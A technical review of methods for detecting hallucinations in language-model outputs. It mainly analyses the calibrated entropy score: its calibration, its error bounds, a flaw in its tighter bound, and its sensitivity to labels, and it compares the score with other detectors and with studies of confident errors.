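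The five criteria imply a broad definition of hallucination. The social criterion penalises stereotypes and culturally insensitive content, so a true statement could lose points for being offensive. But training uses a second definition, based on similarity to a gold answer. For each question, Yang and colleagues sampled nine answers and compared them with the gold answer using BLEURT, a program that rates how close two texts are in meaning. They multiplied the similarity by ten and rounded down to get a target score, with a minimum of 1. The reward was 1 − |predicted score − target score|/9. For example, an answer with a similarity of 0.73 had a target of 7, and a prediction of 5 earned a reward of 0.78.

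Training improved detection more than the criteria did. On answers by Llama-3.1-8B to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, asking the model to evaluate its own answers gave an AUROC of 0.56. The untrained criteria prompt reached 0.67, and training raised that to 0.86. The evaluation labels also came from BLEURT, with a cut-off of 0.5, so the detector may partly have learned what BLEURT scores highly.

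Results with other labels support that suspicion. Under BLEURT labels, the AUROC of SAPLMA, the probe on hidden states, was 0.08 below HCPD's. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, HCPD scored 0.804 and SAPLMA 0.800, even though Yang and colleagues had retrained HCPD to match the new labels. Perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.85 under labels based on ROUGE, a word-overlap measure, to 0.54 under DeepSeek's. Both sets of labels were based on agreement with gold answers, so replacing the oracle can greatly change a detector's AUROC even when the definition is nominally the same.

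Yang and colleagues call HCPD "model-agnostic", mainly in the sense that it reads only text and so can run on any model's answers. They also tested how accurate it is on models it wasn't trained on. After training on answers by Llama-3.1-8B, HCPD reached AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.93 on TriviaQA answers by six other models. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, its AUROC fell to 0.61 for answers by Qwen-2.5-14b. HCPD took 0.23 seconds with one evaluation and 1.13 seconds with five, compared with 0.13 seconds for perplexity.

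### Why correct examples are not enough

All of these approaches use labels somewhere, except a judge that relies on its own knowledge. Karbasi, Montasser and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that in most cases a detector needs more than examples of true statements.

They model the problem as a game. There is a list of possible worlds, L₁, L₂ and so on, and each world is the set of statements that are true in it. An adversary picks one world, K, as the real one, and also picks G, the set of statements that the language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. At each step the adversary reveals one true statement, and it must eventually reveal every true statement. The detector may ask whether a given statement belongs to G or to any world on the list, and then guesses whether the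 model hallucinates. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, though it gets no signal when it has reached that point.

Detection is difficult because true statements can rule out a world that lacks one of them, but never a world that contains all of them and more. Suppose that in world n only statements 1 to n are true, and that in one further world every statement is true. The model can produce every statement. The adversary repeats statement 1 until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates, which it must eventually do because statement 1 might be the only true one. The adversary then reveals statement 2 and repeats it until the detector makes the same guess again, and so on. If this goes on forever, every statement is true and the model never hallucinates, but the detector wrongly guesses infinitely many times that it does. This adapts an argument that E.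 Mark Gold used in the 1960s about learning a language from examples.

Karbasi and colleagues give a different example, in which the statements are whole numbers and the true ones in world i are the multiples of i. They wrongly say that no detector can succeed there. The detector can take the greatest common divisor of the numbers revealed so far. If the true statements are the even numbers, 2 must appear at some point, and from then on the greatest common divisor is 2. The detector then only has to check more and more numbers for an odd one that the model can produce.

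Under the theorem, which does not depend on that example, a detector can succeed exactly when a learner could work out from true statements which world is real. One direction is simple, because a learner that has identified K can check the model's statements against it. For the other direction, the learner runs the detector on each world on the list as if that world were a model's output. True statements eventually eliminate every world that lacks one of them, and the detector eliminates every world that contains something false. The learner then picks the lowest-numbered world that remains. Learning theorists have long known that few collections of worlds can be identified from true statements alone.

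Labelled errors remove the obstacle. In the second version of the game, the adversary reveals every possible statement, true or false, with a correct label. The detector flags the model as hallucinating as soon as it finds a statement that is labelled false and that the model can produce. Any such statement will turn up after finitely many steps, so this works for every list of worlds. But the detector only looks up answers in a list that will eventually cover every statement, rather than generalising from the labels, and no group of experts could supply such a list. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether noisy labels would be enough. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) describes a long line of research on the related problem of identifying a language from lists with false or missing entries.

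They argue that their simplifications, such as error-free examples and unlimited computing power, make the negative result more convincing, since real detectors have neither. However, the game differs from ordinary detection in ways that make it harder or simply different:

- The detector has to decide whether a model ever hallucinates. For real models the answer is almost always yes, and the useful question is which outputs are wrong.
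- It has to become right permanently, while a statistical detector can be useful with known rates of false alarms and misses.
- It sees only statements and has no access to token probabilities, which may carry information about whether a statement is true.

The difference between judging a model and judging an output also explains why two results seem to conflict. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that in a similar game, detection is harder than generation, because it is always possible to learn to generate new true statements. Villani and colleagues cite a result that classifying outputs is easier than generating them, but that result concerns single outputs.

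The theorem therefore does not rule out the calibrated entropy score, even though the score's reference distribution contains only faithful outputs. The score also assumes that hallucinations tend to have higher entropy, and the game includes no such assumption. Correct examples still have a similar limitation in practice. They are enough to estimate how often a threshold will raise a false alarm, but measuring how many hallucinations it catches requires labelled hallucinations.

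## The calibrated entropy score

Villani and colleagues compute the calibrated entropy score (CES) in four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of calibration questions and record the entropy at every token of every answer.
2. Have the oracle label each answer, and drop the ones it labels as hallucinations.
3. Pool the token entropies of the remaining answers into one list. The reference distribution F0(z) is the share of entropies in this list that are at most z.
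4. For each new output, find the mean and the maximum of its token entropies, look both up in F0, and take the geometric mean of the results: CES = √(F0(mean) × F0(max)).

A high score is a sign of hallucination.

As an invented example, suppose the accepted answers leave a pool of ten entropies: 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.0. A new output has four tokens, with entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.6, and seven of the ten pooled entropies are no higher than that, so F0(mean) is 0.7. The maximum is 1.5, so F0(max) is 0.9. The score is √(0.7 × 0.9), or 0.79.

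CES differs from length-normalised entropy mainly because it also uses the maximum, not just the mean. If all four tokens had an entropy of 0.6, the mean would be the same, but the CES would be 0.70. One very uncertain token, perhaps in a name or a date, can therefore raise the score of an otherwise confident answer.

Villani and colleagues acknowledge that this formula looks arbitrary. They compared 44 variants that combined the mean, median, maximum and quartiles in different ways, and this one had the best average rank. However, they chose it using the same 80 model-dataset pairs on which they compared CES with other detectors, which may have given CES a small advantage in that comparison.

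### Calibrating without labels

The label-free variant skips the oracle and pools the entropies of every calibration output. If a share γ of the pooled tokens comes from hallucinated outputs, the resulting distribution differs from F0 by at most γ at any point, plus sampling error. The difference is usually much smaller, because it equals γ times the gap between the faithful and hallucinated distributions. With the median gap of 0.10 from the experiments and 27% of the tokens coming from hallucinated outputs, the reference distribution would shift by 0.027.

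To continue the example, suppose the oracle had rejected an output with entropies of 0.1, 0.5, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4. Adding these to the pool lowers F0(mean) for the new output from 0.7 to 0.6 and F0(max) from 0.9 to 0.8, so its score drops from 0.79 to 0.69. The score of the output with four entropies of 0.6 also drops, from 0.70 to 0.60, so the order of the two stays the same. Since AUROC depends only on order, the variant can work about as well as the labelled version, as it did in the experiments. The variant's score also doesn't depend on any definition of hallucination.

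### Why not use a standard test?

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is the usual way to check whether values come from a known distribution. It compares the share of the output's entropies that are at most z with F0(z) for every z, and uses the largest gap. For the four-token output, the largest gap is 0.15, just below z = 1.5, where 75% of the output's entropies and 90% of the pool's are at most z.

Villani and colleagues note that the test can perform poorly on short outputs because they have too few tokens. To be significant at the 5% level, a gap must exceed about 0.62 with four tokens and 0.41 with ten. The median gap in the experiments was 0.10, which is significant only with about 180 tokens or more.

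The test also reacts to unusually low entropies. If all four tokens had an entropy of 0, the gap would be 0.9 and the test would reject the output, even though the model was extremely confident. CES would give that output a score of only 0.10. In the experiments, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test had a median AUROC of 0.56 with labelled calibration, compared with 0.65 for CES.

### How many calibration outputs are enough?

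The pooled entropies are a sample, so the F0 computed from them differs from the true one. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, the chance that the estimated and true distributions differ by more than ε at any point is at most 2 exp(−2Rε²) for R independent draws. Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, credit the constant 2 to Pascal Massart.

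The number of draws is not known in advance here, because outputs vary in length. Villani and colleagues therefore prove a version for random lengths. For L faithful outputs, each with a random length T, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most

2 (E[exp(−2Tε²)])^L ≤ 2 exp(−2Lε²),

where E is the average over possible lengths. The proof treats the lengths as fixed, applies the ordinary inequality to the total number of tokens, and then averages over the lengths. The simpler expression on the right covers the worst case, in which every output has a single token.

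For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, the simpler expression requires ln(2/0.05)/(2 × 0.05²) outputs, which rounds up to 738. If each output had at least ten tokens, 74 would be enough. Each experiment used at most 500 outputs in total, so none had 738 faithful ones. But 365 faithful outputs of ten tokens each would bring the error in F0 down to about 0.02, provided the tokens were independent.

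A small error in F0 can cause a much larger error in the score. The paper shows that if F0 is accurate to within ε, CES is accurate to within √(2ε). For ε = 0.05, the score could be off by up to 0.32, so an output with a true score of 0.60 could get anything from 0.28 to 0.92. Guaranteeing the score to within 0.05 with this bound would take about 1.2 million one-token outputs, or 118,000 ten-token outputs.

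These figures, which are not in the paper, make the score look less reliable than it is. The square root is steepest near zero, so the errors are largest when F0(mean) is close to 0. Even there, a slightly more careful argument limits the error to √ε, or 0.22. In the worked example, changing both 0.7 and 0.9 by 0.05 in the same direction would move the score only to 0.74 or 0.84. Villani and colleagues also prove a better bound for outputs where both F0 values are at least η. This bound is 2ε/η, which is 0.20 when η = 0.5.

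The worst-case error is harmless because adding 0.22 to a score near zero would not take it past any sensible threshold. The paper argues instead that CES would correctly identify such an output as atypical. This is not quite right, since CES gives an output with unusually low entropy a low score and does not flag it.

### The error-rate theorem

The paper's main theorem is that longer outputs are easier to classify. It assumes that the token entropies of a faithful output are independent draws from F0, and those of a hallucinated output are independent draws from another distribution, F1. F0 and F1 have means μ0 and μ1 and maximum values ζ0 and ζ1. The output has m tokens and the vocabulary has d.

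The user chooses two numbers, μ and ζ, which set the threshold at c = √(F0(μ) × F0(ζ)). Two bounds follow:

- **False alarms.** If μ > μ0 and ζ > ζ0, the chance that a faithful output scores above c is at most exp(−2m(μ − μ0)²/(ln d)²).
- **Misses.** If μ < μ1 and ζ < ζ1, the chance that a hallucinated output scores below c is at most F1(ζ)^m + exp(−2m(μ1 − μ)²/(ln d)²).

Both bounds shrink exponentially as m grows. The exponential terms come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent values is likely to stray from its expected value. The term F1(ζ)^m is the chance that none of the m tokens has an entropy above ζ.

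The speed at which the bounds shrink depends on the numbers, which the paper does not work through. Suppose μ is 0.2 above the faithful mean. The table gives the resulting bound on the false alarm rate for entropies computed from a full vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and for entropies computed from only the top 20 probabilities, where ln 20 replaces ln d:

| Tokens in the output | Bound with the full vocabulary | Bound with the top 20 |
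|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 91% |
| 100 | 94% | 41% |
| 340 | 82% | 5% |
| 5,200 | 5% | Nearly 0% |

For a ten-token answer, the theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing. Answers in the experiments were also short, with median lengths of 4 to 15 tokens depending on the dataset. For the exponential term in the bound on misses to be equally small, the hallucinated mean would have to be another 0.2 above μ, or 0.4 above the faithful mean.

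The bounds are loose because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible entropies, from 0 to ln d. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the range extends to 11.8, although most entropies are close to 0. The top-20 column looks better mainly because its range ends at 3.0. Using fewer probabilities does not make the detector more accurate, and it could make the gap smaller than 0.2.

The theorem also uses the true F0, so it does not include the calibration error. In practice, the threshold is applied to a score computed from the estimated F0, and the paper gives no single guarantee that covers both errors.

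### What the theorem requires of the highest entropies

Both error rates can go to zero at the same threshold ζ only if ζ lies above ζ0 and below ζ1. Such a threshold exists only if hallucinated outputs can produce higher entropies than any faithful output can. This condition is hard to meet because faithful answers can also contain very uncertain tokens, such as where several wordings are equally good.

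Even if the condition holds, F1(ζ)^m can shrink slowly as m grows. If one hallucinated token in a thousand exceeds the faithful maximum, F1(ζ) is 0.999 at best, and F1(ζ)^m falls to 5% only at about 3,000 tokens.

The condition is stronger than necessary, though. Suppose both distributions have the same maximum. A long enough output of either kind will then contain a token close to that maximum, so F0(max) approaches 1 for both. The mean can still separate them, as long as F0 is higher at μ1 than at μ0. So if the tokens are independent, long outputs become easy to classify under weaker conditions than the theorem requires.

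### An error in the "tighter bound"

The formal version of the theorem adds a tighter bound on misses, but the condition for that bound is reversed. The proof uses the fact that the maximum is never below the mean, so CES is never below F0(mean). A hallucinated output can therefore score below c only if its mean entropy is below F0⁻¹(c), the lowest entropy at which F0 reaches c. The proof then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability of such a low mean.

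This works if F0⁻¹(c) is below μ1, because a long output's mean is unlikely to fall far below its expected value. But the theorem requires c > F0(μ1), which puts F0⁻¹(c) above μ1. The mean of a long output will then almost certainly be below F0⁻¹(c), and Hoeffding's inequality does not bound that probability.

A counterexample shows that the printed bound is false. It uses the ten-entropy pool from the worked example as F0, and 99.9% of its hallucinated tokens have an entropy of 0.6, while the rest have 1.5. With μ = 0.4 and ζ = 1.4, c is √(0.6 × 0.9) = 0.73. F0(μ1) is 0.7, so the theorem's condition holds. For outputs of 100 tokens, with ln d set to ln 20, the printed bound implies that at most 14% of hallucinations score below c. But 90% of them consist entirely of tokens with an entropy of 0.6, and these score 0.70, which is below c.

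Changing the condition to c < F0(μ1) repairs the proof. The theorem's other bounds do not depend on this one, so they are unaffected.

### Are token entropies independent?

The calibration bound and the theorem both assume that the tokens of a faithful output are independent draws from the same distribution. Villani and colleagues accept that this is not strictly true. To try to measure how far off it is, they computed the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each token's entropy and the next one's, for 18,705 outputs.

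The median autocorrelation, ρ, was 0.061. At this level, tokens carry an estimated 89% as much information as the same number of independent tokens, based on the ratio (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But in 15.8% of the outputs, ρ was above 0.3 or below −0.3, and at 0.3 the ratio is only 54%. About a fifth of the outputs also fell outside the range that should contain 95% of independent sequences, roughly four times as many as expected by chance.

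The measurement is not very informative for short outputs. With ten tokens, the range for independent sequences is −0.62 to 0.62, so only very strong dependence would fall outside it. Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, found that every method they tested estimated autocorrelation poorly from ten points. In another simulation study, *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, all the methods underestimated autocorrelation when there were few points, so the true median could well be higher than 0.061.

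Some outputs also have higher entropies throughout, a kind of dependence that lag-1 autocorrelation is not designed to detect because the usual formula compares each token with the average of its own output. Suppose half of the faithful outputs answer easy questions, with an average entropy of 0.2, and the other half answer hard ones, with an average of 0.6. The pooled mean, μ0, is 0.4. With μ set at 0.5, false alarms should disappear as outputs get longer, according to the theorem. But the mean of a long answer to a hard question approaches 0.6, so the detector would flag nearly all of those answers, which make up half of the faithful outputs.

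Entropies also vary with a token's role and position. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, recorded more than a million token entropies while Qwen3-8B worked on competition maths problems. Entropy tended to be highest at words that connect or open steps of reasoning, such as "however" and "suppose", and lowest at word endings and fragments of code or formulas. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) used four language models to measure how predictable English texts are. Uncertainty about what comes next kept falling as the context grew, up to about 10,000 characters. That study measured existing texts rather than answers written by a model, but it suggests that the entropies of early and late tokens may follow different distributions.

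### The synthetic check

The real answers were too short to show whether errors shrink exponentially with length, so Villani and colleagues built artificial ones. They put the token entropies from all their experiments into two pools, one faithful and one hallucinated, and drew independent samples of 5 to 5,000 entropies from each. They built F0 from 30% of the faithful pool. They chose the threshold that maximized the detection rate minus the false alarm rate for 50-token sequences, and used it at every length.

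Both error rates fell roughly exponentially and stayed below the theorem's bounds. They were around 30% to 40% at about ten tokens and below 0.1% by 1,000 tokens. Since there were only 1,000 sequences of each kind at each length, a rate below 0.1% means the detector made no errors, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%.

The check confirms the mathematics but not the assumption behind it, because it draws tokens independently. This removes the dependence between neighbouring tokens and the differences between easy and hard questions, both of which are present in real 1,000-token answers.

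Mixing all the experiments may also have made the two pools easier to tell apart. Models and tasks with many wrong answers contribute more to the hallucinated pool. If those models and tasks also generally have higher entropies, part of the difference between the pools comes from the model and task rather than from whether the answers were right. A detector used on one model and one task would not benefit from this.

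### Why the score is not a p-value

A p-value is the chance that a faithful output would look at least as suspicious as the one observed. CES lies between 0 and 1 and comes from a reference distribution, but a score of 0.95 would correspond to a p-value of 5% only if, at every length, 5% of faithful outputs scored above 0.95.

For a single token, this is how F0 works. A faithful token's entropy exceeds the 95th percentile of F0 5% of the time. But the maximum of several tokens is more likely to be high than any one of them. If the tokens are independent and F0 is continuous, the expected value of F0(max) for a faithful output of m tokens is m/(m + 1), and the chance that it exceeds 0.95 is 1 − 0.95^m. The paper does not give these figures:

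| Tokens in a faithful output | Expected F0(max) | Chance that F0(max) exceeds 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 40% |
| 15 | 0.94 | 54% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99% |

Median output lengths in the experiments range from 4 to 15 tokens. As length increases across that range, the chance of a very high F0(max) nearly triples even without any hallucination. At 100 tokens, F0(max) is close to 1 for almost every output, so it hardly helps to distinguish them.

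By contrast, F0(mean) approaches F0(μ0) as a faithful output gets longer, because the output's mean entropy approaches μ0. The score therefore approaches √F0(μ0). This limit is often high because token entropies are very uneven. In Wang and colleagues' data, about half were below 0.01, while 20% were above 0.672, so the average must have been at least 0.13, far above the median. F0 compares the mean with the entropies of single tokens, so even an ordinary mean often gets a high value.

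An exponential distribution, in which low values are common and high ones increasingly rare, shows how much output length can matter. One-token faithful outputs would have an average CES of 0.50, while very long ones would all score close to 0.80. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 would reduce the share of these faithful outputs flagged from 30% to 15% for one-token outputs, and from nearly all to almost none for very long ones. The theorem guarantees vanishing false alarms only for thresholds above the limit.

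Moslonka and colleagues designed their own entropy-based score so that an interface can display it token by token as the model writes. A running CES would be harder to interpret, because its maximum can only rise as the answer grows.

In real outputs, a falling mean may offset some of the rise in F0(max). *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured how several uncertainty scores vary with the length of outputs by Llama-3.1-8B. In translation, summarisation and maths problems, mean token entropy fell as the outputs got longer, even though averaging is supposed to remove the effect of length. Translation quality was mostly unrelated to length, so the lower entropy of longer translations did not mean they were better. Longer answers to the maths problems tended to be less accurate, so the mean alone would make the answers that were more likely to be wrong look safer.

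The net effect on CES has to be measured. Villani and colleagues grouped outputs by length and found that AUROC was higher for longer ones. But AUROC within a group compares only outputs of similar length, so it does not measure whether one threshold gives the same false alarm rate in every group.

### How comparable are the scores?

The claim that scores are comparable across models and tasks without a new threshold is partly right. Looking up entropies in each model's own F0 removes differences of scale. For example, if all of one model's entropies were exactly twice another's, the two models would get identical scores.

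The score still depends on the shape of the distribution. If faithful entropies were spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, F0(μ0) would be 0.5, and very long faithful outputs would score about 0.71. If the entropies followed the exponential distribution, these outputs would score about 0.80. A threshold of 0.75 would therefore flag almost none of them under the even distribution and almost all of them under the exponential one, even if both distributions had been estimated perfectly.

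Differences in length add to the problem. A maths problem may need dozens of tokens of working, while the answer to a trivia question may need only four. With a shared threshold, the detector could have very different false alarm rates on the two tasks, even if it ranked outputs equally well within each.

The simplest remedy is to choose a separate threshold for each task and range of lengths, but that loses the convenience the paper claims. Vashurin and colleagues propose a correction that could also be applied to CES, although they did not test this. They fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from the output's length, then subtract the prediction from the score. This needs no labels. A valid p-value would require comparing the score with the scores of whole faithful outputs rather than of single tokens.

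Removing the effect of length entirely can also discard useful information. If longer answers to maths problems are wrong more often, letting the score rise with length improves its ranking of the answers. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line that predicts quality from length, and use it to restore the part of the trend that reflects real differences in quality. This step requires outputs already rated for quality against reference answers.

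## How much the oracle's definition changes the score

The oracle's definition of hallucination can influence the calibrated entropy score (CES) only through the calibration labels, which determine which outputs' token entropies form the reference distribution, F0. If very different labels lead to nearly the same ranking of outputs, the definition hardly affects which outputs the detector ranks first. Villani and colleagues ran two relevant experiments, although they were testing how well CES copes with bad labels.

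### Damaging the calibration labels

The reference pool was contaminated by replacing up to half of it with token entropies from hallucinated answers. The median AUROC over the 80 model-dataset pairs was 0.6531 with a clean pool and 0.6533 with half of it replaced.

They also flipped between 0.1% and 50% of the calibration labels at random, rebuilt F0 from the answers now labelled faithful, and measured AUROC against the original labels. They repeated this 30 times at each flip rate. The median AUROC was 0.6531 with the original labels and 0.6530 with half of them flipped.

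Flipping half the labels at random makes them uninformative, so the answers labelled faithful are a random half of the calibration set, with about the same share of hallucinations as the whole set. The label-free variant of CES uses the whole set, so the two were bound to give nearly the same result, and they did. Villani and colleagues do not report flipping every label, which would have been a harder test because F0 would then have come entirely from hallucinated answers.

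The labels did not help even when nobody had tampered with them. In all 80 pairs, the labelled and label-free versions had AUROCs within about 0.005 of each other, and the label-free version scored slightly higher in 79% of the pairs. Villani and colleagues calibrated and evaluated on the same answers, so the labelled version already had the oracle's label for every answer it ranked.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares an output's entropies with the whole of F0, depended more on the labels, but not by much. Its AUROC fell from 0.431 to 0.421 when half the pool came from hallucinated answers. (Both figures are well below the 0.555 that the paper gives elsewhere for this test, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

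### Why the labels matter so little

The main reason is that faithful and hallucinated answers have very similar token entropies. The largest gap between their cumulative distributions was 0.10 in the median pair, and between 0.06 and 0.13 in the middle half of the pairs. A half-and-half mixture lies midway between the two distributions, so in the median pair it differs from F0 by at most about 0.05. With a gap of 0.10, the entropy of a single token could separate the two groups with an AUROC of at most about 0.60. CES can do better because it combines several tokens.

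Villani and colleagues argue that the distributions also differ in shape. The difference between them was statistically significant in 72 of the 80 pairs, and in all 80 after they subtracted each group's mean. But subtracting the means can create a difference. Suppose that half of the tokens in each group have an entropy of 0, and that the group means are 0.3 and 0.4. Subtracting the means moves those tokens to −0.3 in one group and −0.4 in the other. This produces a gap of 0.5 between the cumulative distributions, even if the original gap was only 0.1. Real token entropies also cluster near zero, so the result in all 80 pairs is weak evidence of a difference in shape.

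The formula for CES limits the influence of the labels too. CES looks up an output's mean and maximum entropy in F0, a non-decreasing function. If one output has both a higher mean and a higher maximum than another, it can't score lower, whatever the labels are.

Even then, two outputs usually change order only if their scores are close. Suppose one output has a mean of 0.3 and a maximum of 2.0, with F0(0.3) = 0.60 and F0(2.0) = 1.00, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a maximum of 1.2, with F0(0.5) = 0.70 and F0(1.2) = 0.90. Their scores are 0.77 and 0.79. If new labels lower F0(0.5) to 0.65 and change nothing else, the second score drops to 0.76 and the order reverses. A change of that size would not have reversed scores of 0.60 and 0.79.

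### Robust to bad labels, or unaffected by the definition?

Villani and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of robustness. They note that language models used as judges are typically 80% to 90% accurate, and conclude that CES can use such labels "without any performance penalty". This is right for ranking, where a user could even skip the labels.

However, a detector that hardly responds to mistakes in the labels will also hardly respond to deliberate changes in them. The argument has four steps:

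1. The definition of hallucination enters CES only through the calibration labels.
2. Changing those labels barely changes how CES ranks outputs.
3. Two definitions therefore lead to nearly the same ranking, even if they disagree about which outputs are hallucinations.
4. CES can therefore serve both definitions only to the extent that, under each of them, hallucinations have higher entropy than faithful outputs.

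Two of the Apollo 11 summaries give a year. The 1969 summary is the hallucination if a summary must be supported by the article, while the 1968 summary is the hallucination if it must be true. Unless the two scores are equal, CES ranks this pair correctly under one definition and wrongly under the other, and recalibrating with the other definition would seldom reverse the order.

The second step is the weakest because it uses random label flips to stand in for a new definition. Random flips affect all kinds of answers equally, so the reference pool still looks like a random sample. A new definition would relabel particular kinds of answers, such as all those with details that the source doesn't contain, and these might have unusual entropies.

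A rough calculation suggests the step still holds for many definitions. Suppose each of two definitions rejects answers containing 27% of the tokens, and the gap between accepted and rejected tokens is 0.10 in both cases. Each reference distribution then differs from the full pool by at most 0.027, so the two differ by at most 0.054. A definition that separated high-entropy from low-entropy answers more sharply could move F0 further, but it could not reverse the order of two outputs when one has both the higher mean and the higher maximum.

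A direct test would calibrate CES once with each of two definitions, then measure the AUROC of both versions against both sets of labels. If the argument is right, changing the calibration labels would barely affect the AUROC, while changing the evaluation labels could affect it a lot. Villani and colleagues had word-overlap labels that they could have used for part of this test, but none of the paper's 21 tables gives results for them.

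Perplexity uses no labels, so new labels don't change its ranking. Its AUROC still fell sharply in Yang and colleagues' experiments when a judge's labels replaced labels based on word overlap. For a probe trained on hidden states, new training labels can change the ranking too. If half of those labels were flipped at random, the probe would have nothing to learn from.

Villani and colleagues also list as a limitation that the quality of CES is "bounded by the calibration oracle". This is hard to reconcile with their finding that random labels work just as well. The oracle does matter for choosing a threshold and measuring error rates, since both require labelled outputs. But a threshold only divides the ranking into two parts, so it cannot move a confident falsehood above an uncertain truth.

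CES is therefore definition-agnostic in the sense that changing the oracle's definition of a hallucination has little effect on its scores. This helps when the labels are noisy and the errors of interest come with high entropy, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to detect a different kind of error by changing the oracle.

### Confident errors

If hallucinated and faithful outputs had the same distribution of token entropies, any test based on that distribution would have an AUROC of 0.5. Villani and colleagues give the example of a model trained on incorrect data. In their experiments, CES generally had a higher AUROC where the gap between the distributions was larger (rank correlation 0.66).

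Some errors come close to this limit. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied "self-consistent" errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and sampled 15 more. A wrong greedy answer counted as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise. A language model judged correctness by comparing answers with a gold answer.

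They then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, mixed with equal numbers of correct answers. These are the average AUROCs over four models and two question sets, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.91 | 0.81 |

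The result for semantic entropy follows partly from how Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors. They chose errors where the samples agreed, and semantic entropy measures disagreement among samples. The samples for some correct answers did vary, which can push the AUROC below 0.5. The drop for token probability is more informative because they did not use token probability to select the errors.

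These results also nearly provide the missing test of two definitions. One definition counts only inconsistent errors as hallucinations, much as Farquhar and colleagues do with confabulations, and the other counts only self-consistent errors. Token probability does not depend on labels, yet it works fairly well under one definition and is little better than guessing under the other. The probe's performance drops less, perhaps partly because Tan and colleagues trained it separately for each kind of error. They did not test CES, but it uses the same next-token probabilities, so its performance would probably drop about as much as token probability's.

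A detector's overall AUROC therefore depends on the mix of errors. AUROC averages over the hallucinated outputs, so if a share s of the errors were self-consistent, token probability would have an overall AUROC of about 0.56s + 0.75(1 − s). That is 0.71 if 20% of the errors are self-consistent and 0.64 if 60% are.

That share may grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted errors for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. All nine models date from 2024, so this may not hold for newer ones.

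"Self-consistent" errors can also include wrong answers that a model doesn't always give. If a model gave a certain wrong answer 82% of the time, all 15 samples would still agree on it in about one case in 20. Tan and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours the most probable tokens and so makes agreement more likely than at a temperature of 1.

Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each question and answer, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and combined its score with the original probe's. This raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86. In one test with a 72-billion-parameter second model, ignoring the original probe gave the best results, so much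 of the gain may come from using a stronger model.

A model can also be confident and wrong about something it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with a different introduction. The introduction described either a child asking for help with a school project or a student taking a test that he only needs to pass. When the model gave a wrong answer, they measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy.

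The threshold for each measure was the one that best separated wrong answers from correct ones. Even so, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the "certain" side. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions seemed to make the problem worse. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability above 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's wrong answers were above 0.9.

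These percentages cover only questions the model could otherwise answer correctly, asked after introductions meant to cause mistakes, so they don't show how common confident errors are in ordinary use. The introduction about Bob describes him as the weaker student, so a model might give wrong answers to match that role. Measuring only the first token can also miss uncertainty later in the answer, which CES might detect.

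Simhi and colleagues checked whether the confident errors were just noise. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, they compared the questions that produced confident errors under each introduction. Of all the questions in either set, 27% were in both, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors. Confident errors therefore tend to recur on the same questions. This does not prove that they have a separate cause, since a model may be more confident about some questions than others, whether or not it is right.

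### Four kinds of error

Confident errors can arise because a model has learned something false, or because something in the prompt leads it away from what it knows. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, separate these cases from two in which a model is uncertain. They test whether the model has the relevant knowledge, for example by asking about a fact directly, and then run the original question six more times:

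| Kind of error | How they identify it | What they expect to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | Tested directly, the model favours a wrong answer | Checking against external evidence |
| Knowledge deficit | Tested directly, the model is undecided | Uncertainty or hidden states |
| Context distraction | The model has the knowledge, but gets the original question wrong five or six times out of six | Removing keywords from the prompt |
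| Unstable inference | The model has the knowledge, and gets the original question wrong two to four times out of six | Uncertainty or hidden states |

Tong and colleagues illustrate context distraction with a question that asks whether a musician linked to Warner Bros. Records but not to the All-Stars is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. Clapton was linked to the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. They suggest that the model associates Warner Bros. more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart, and that this outweighed the clue about the All-Stars.

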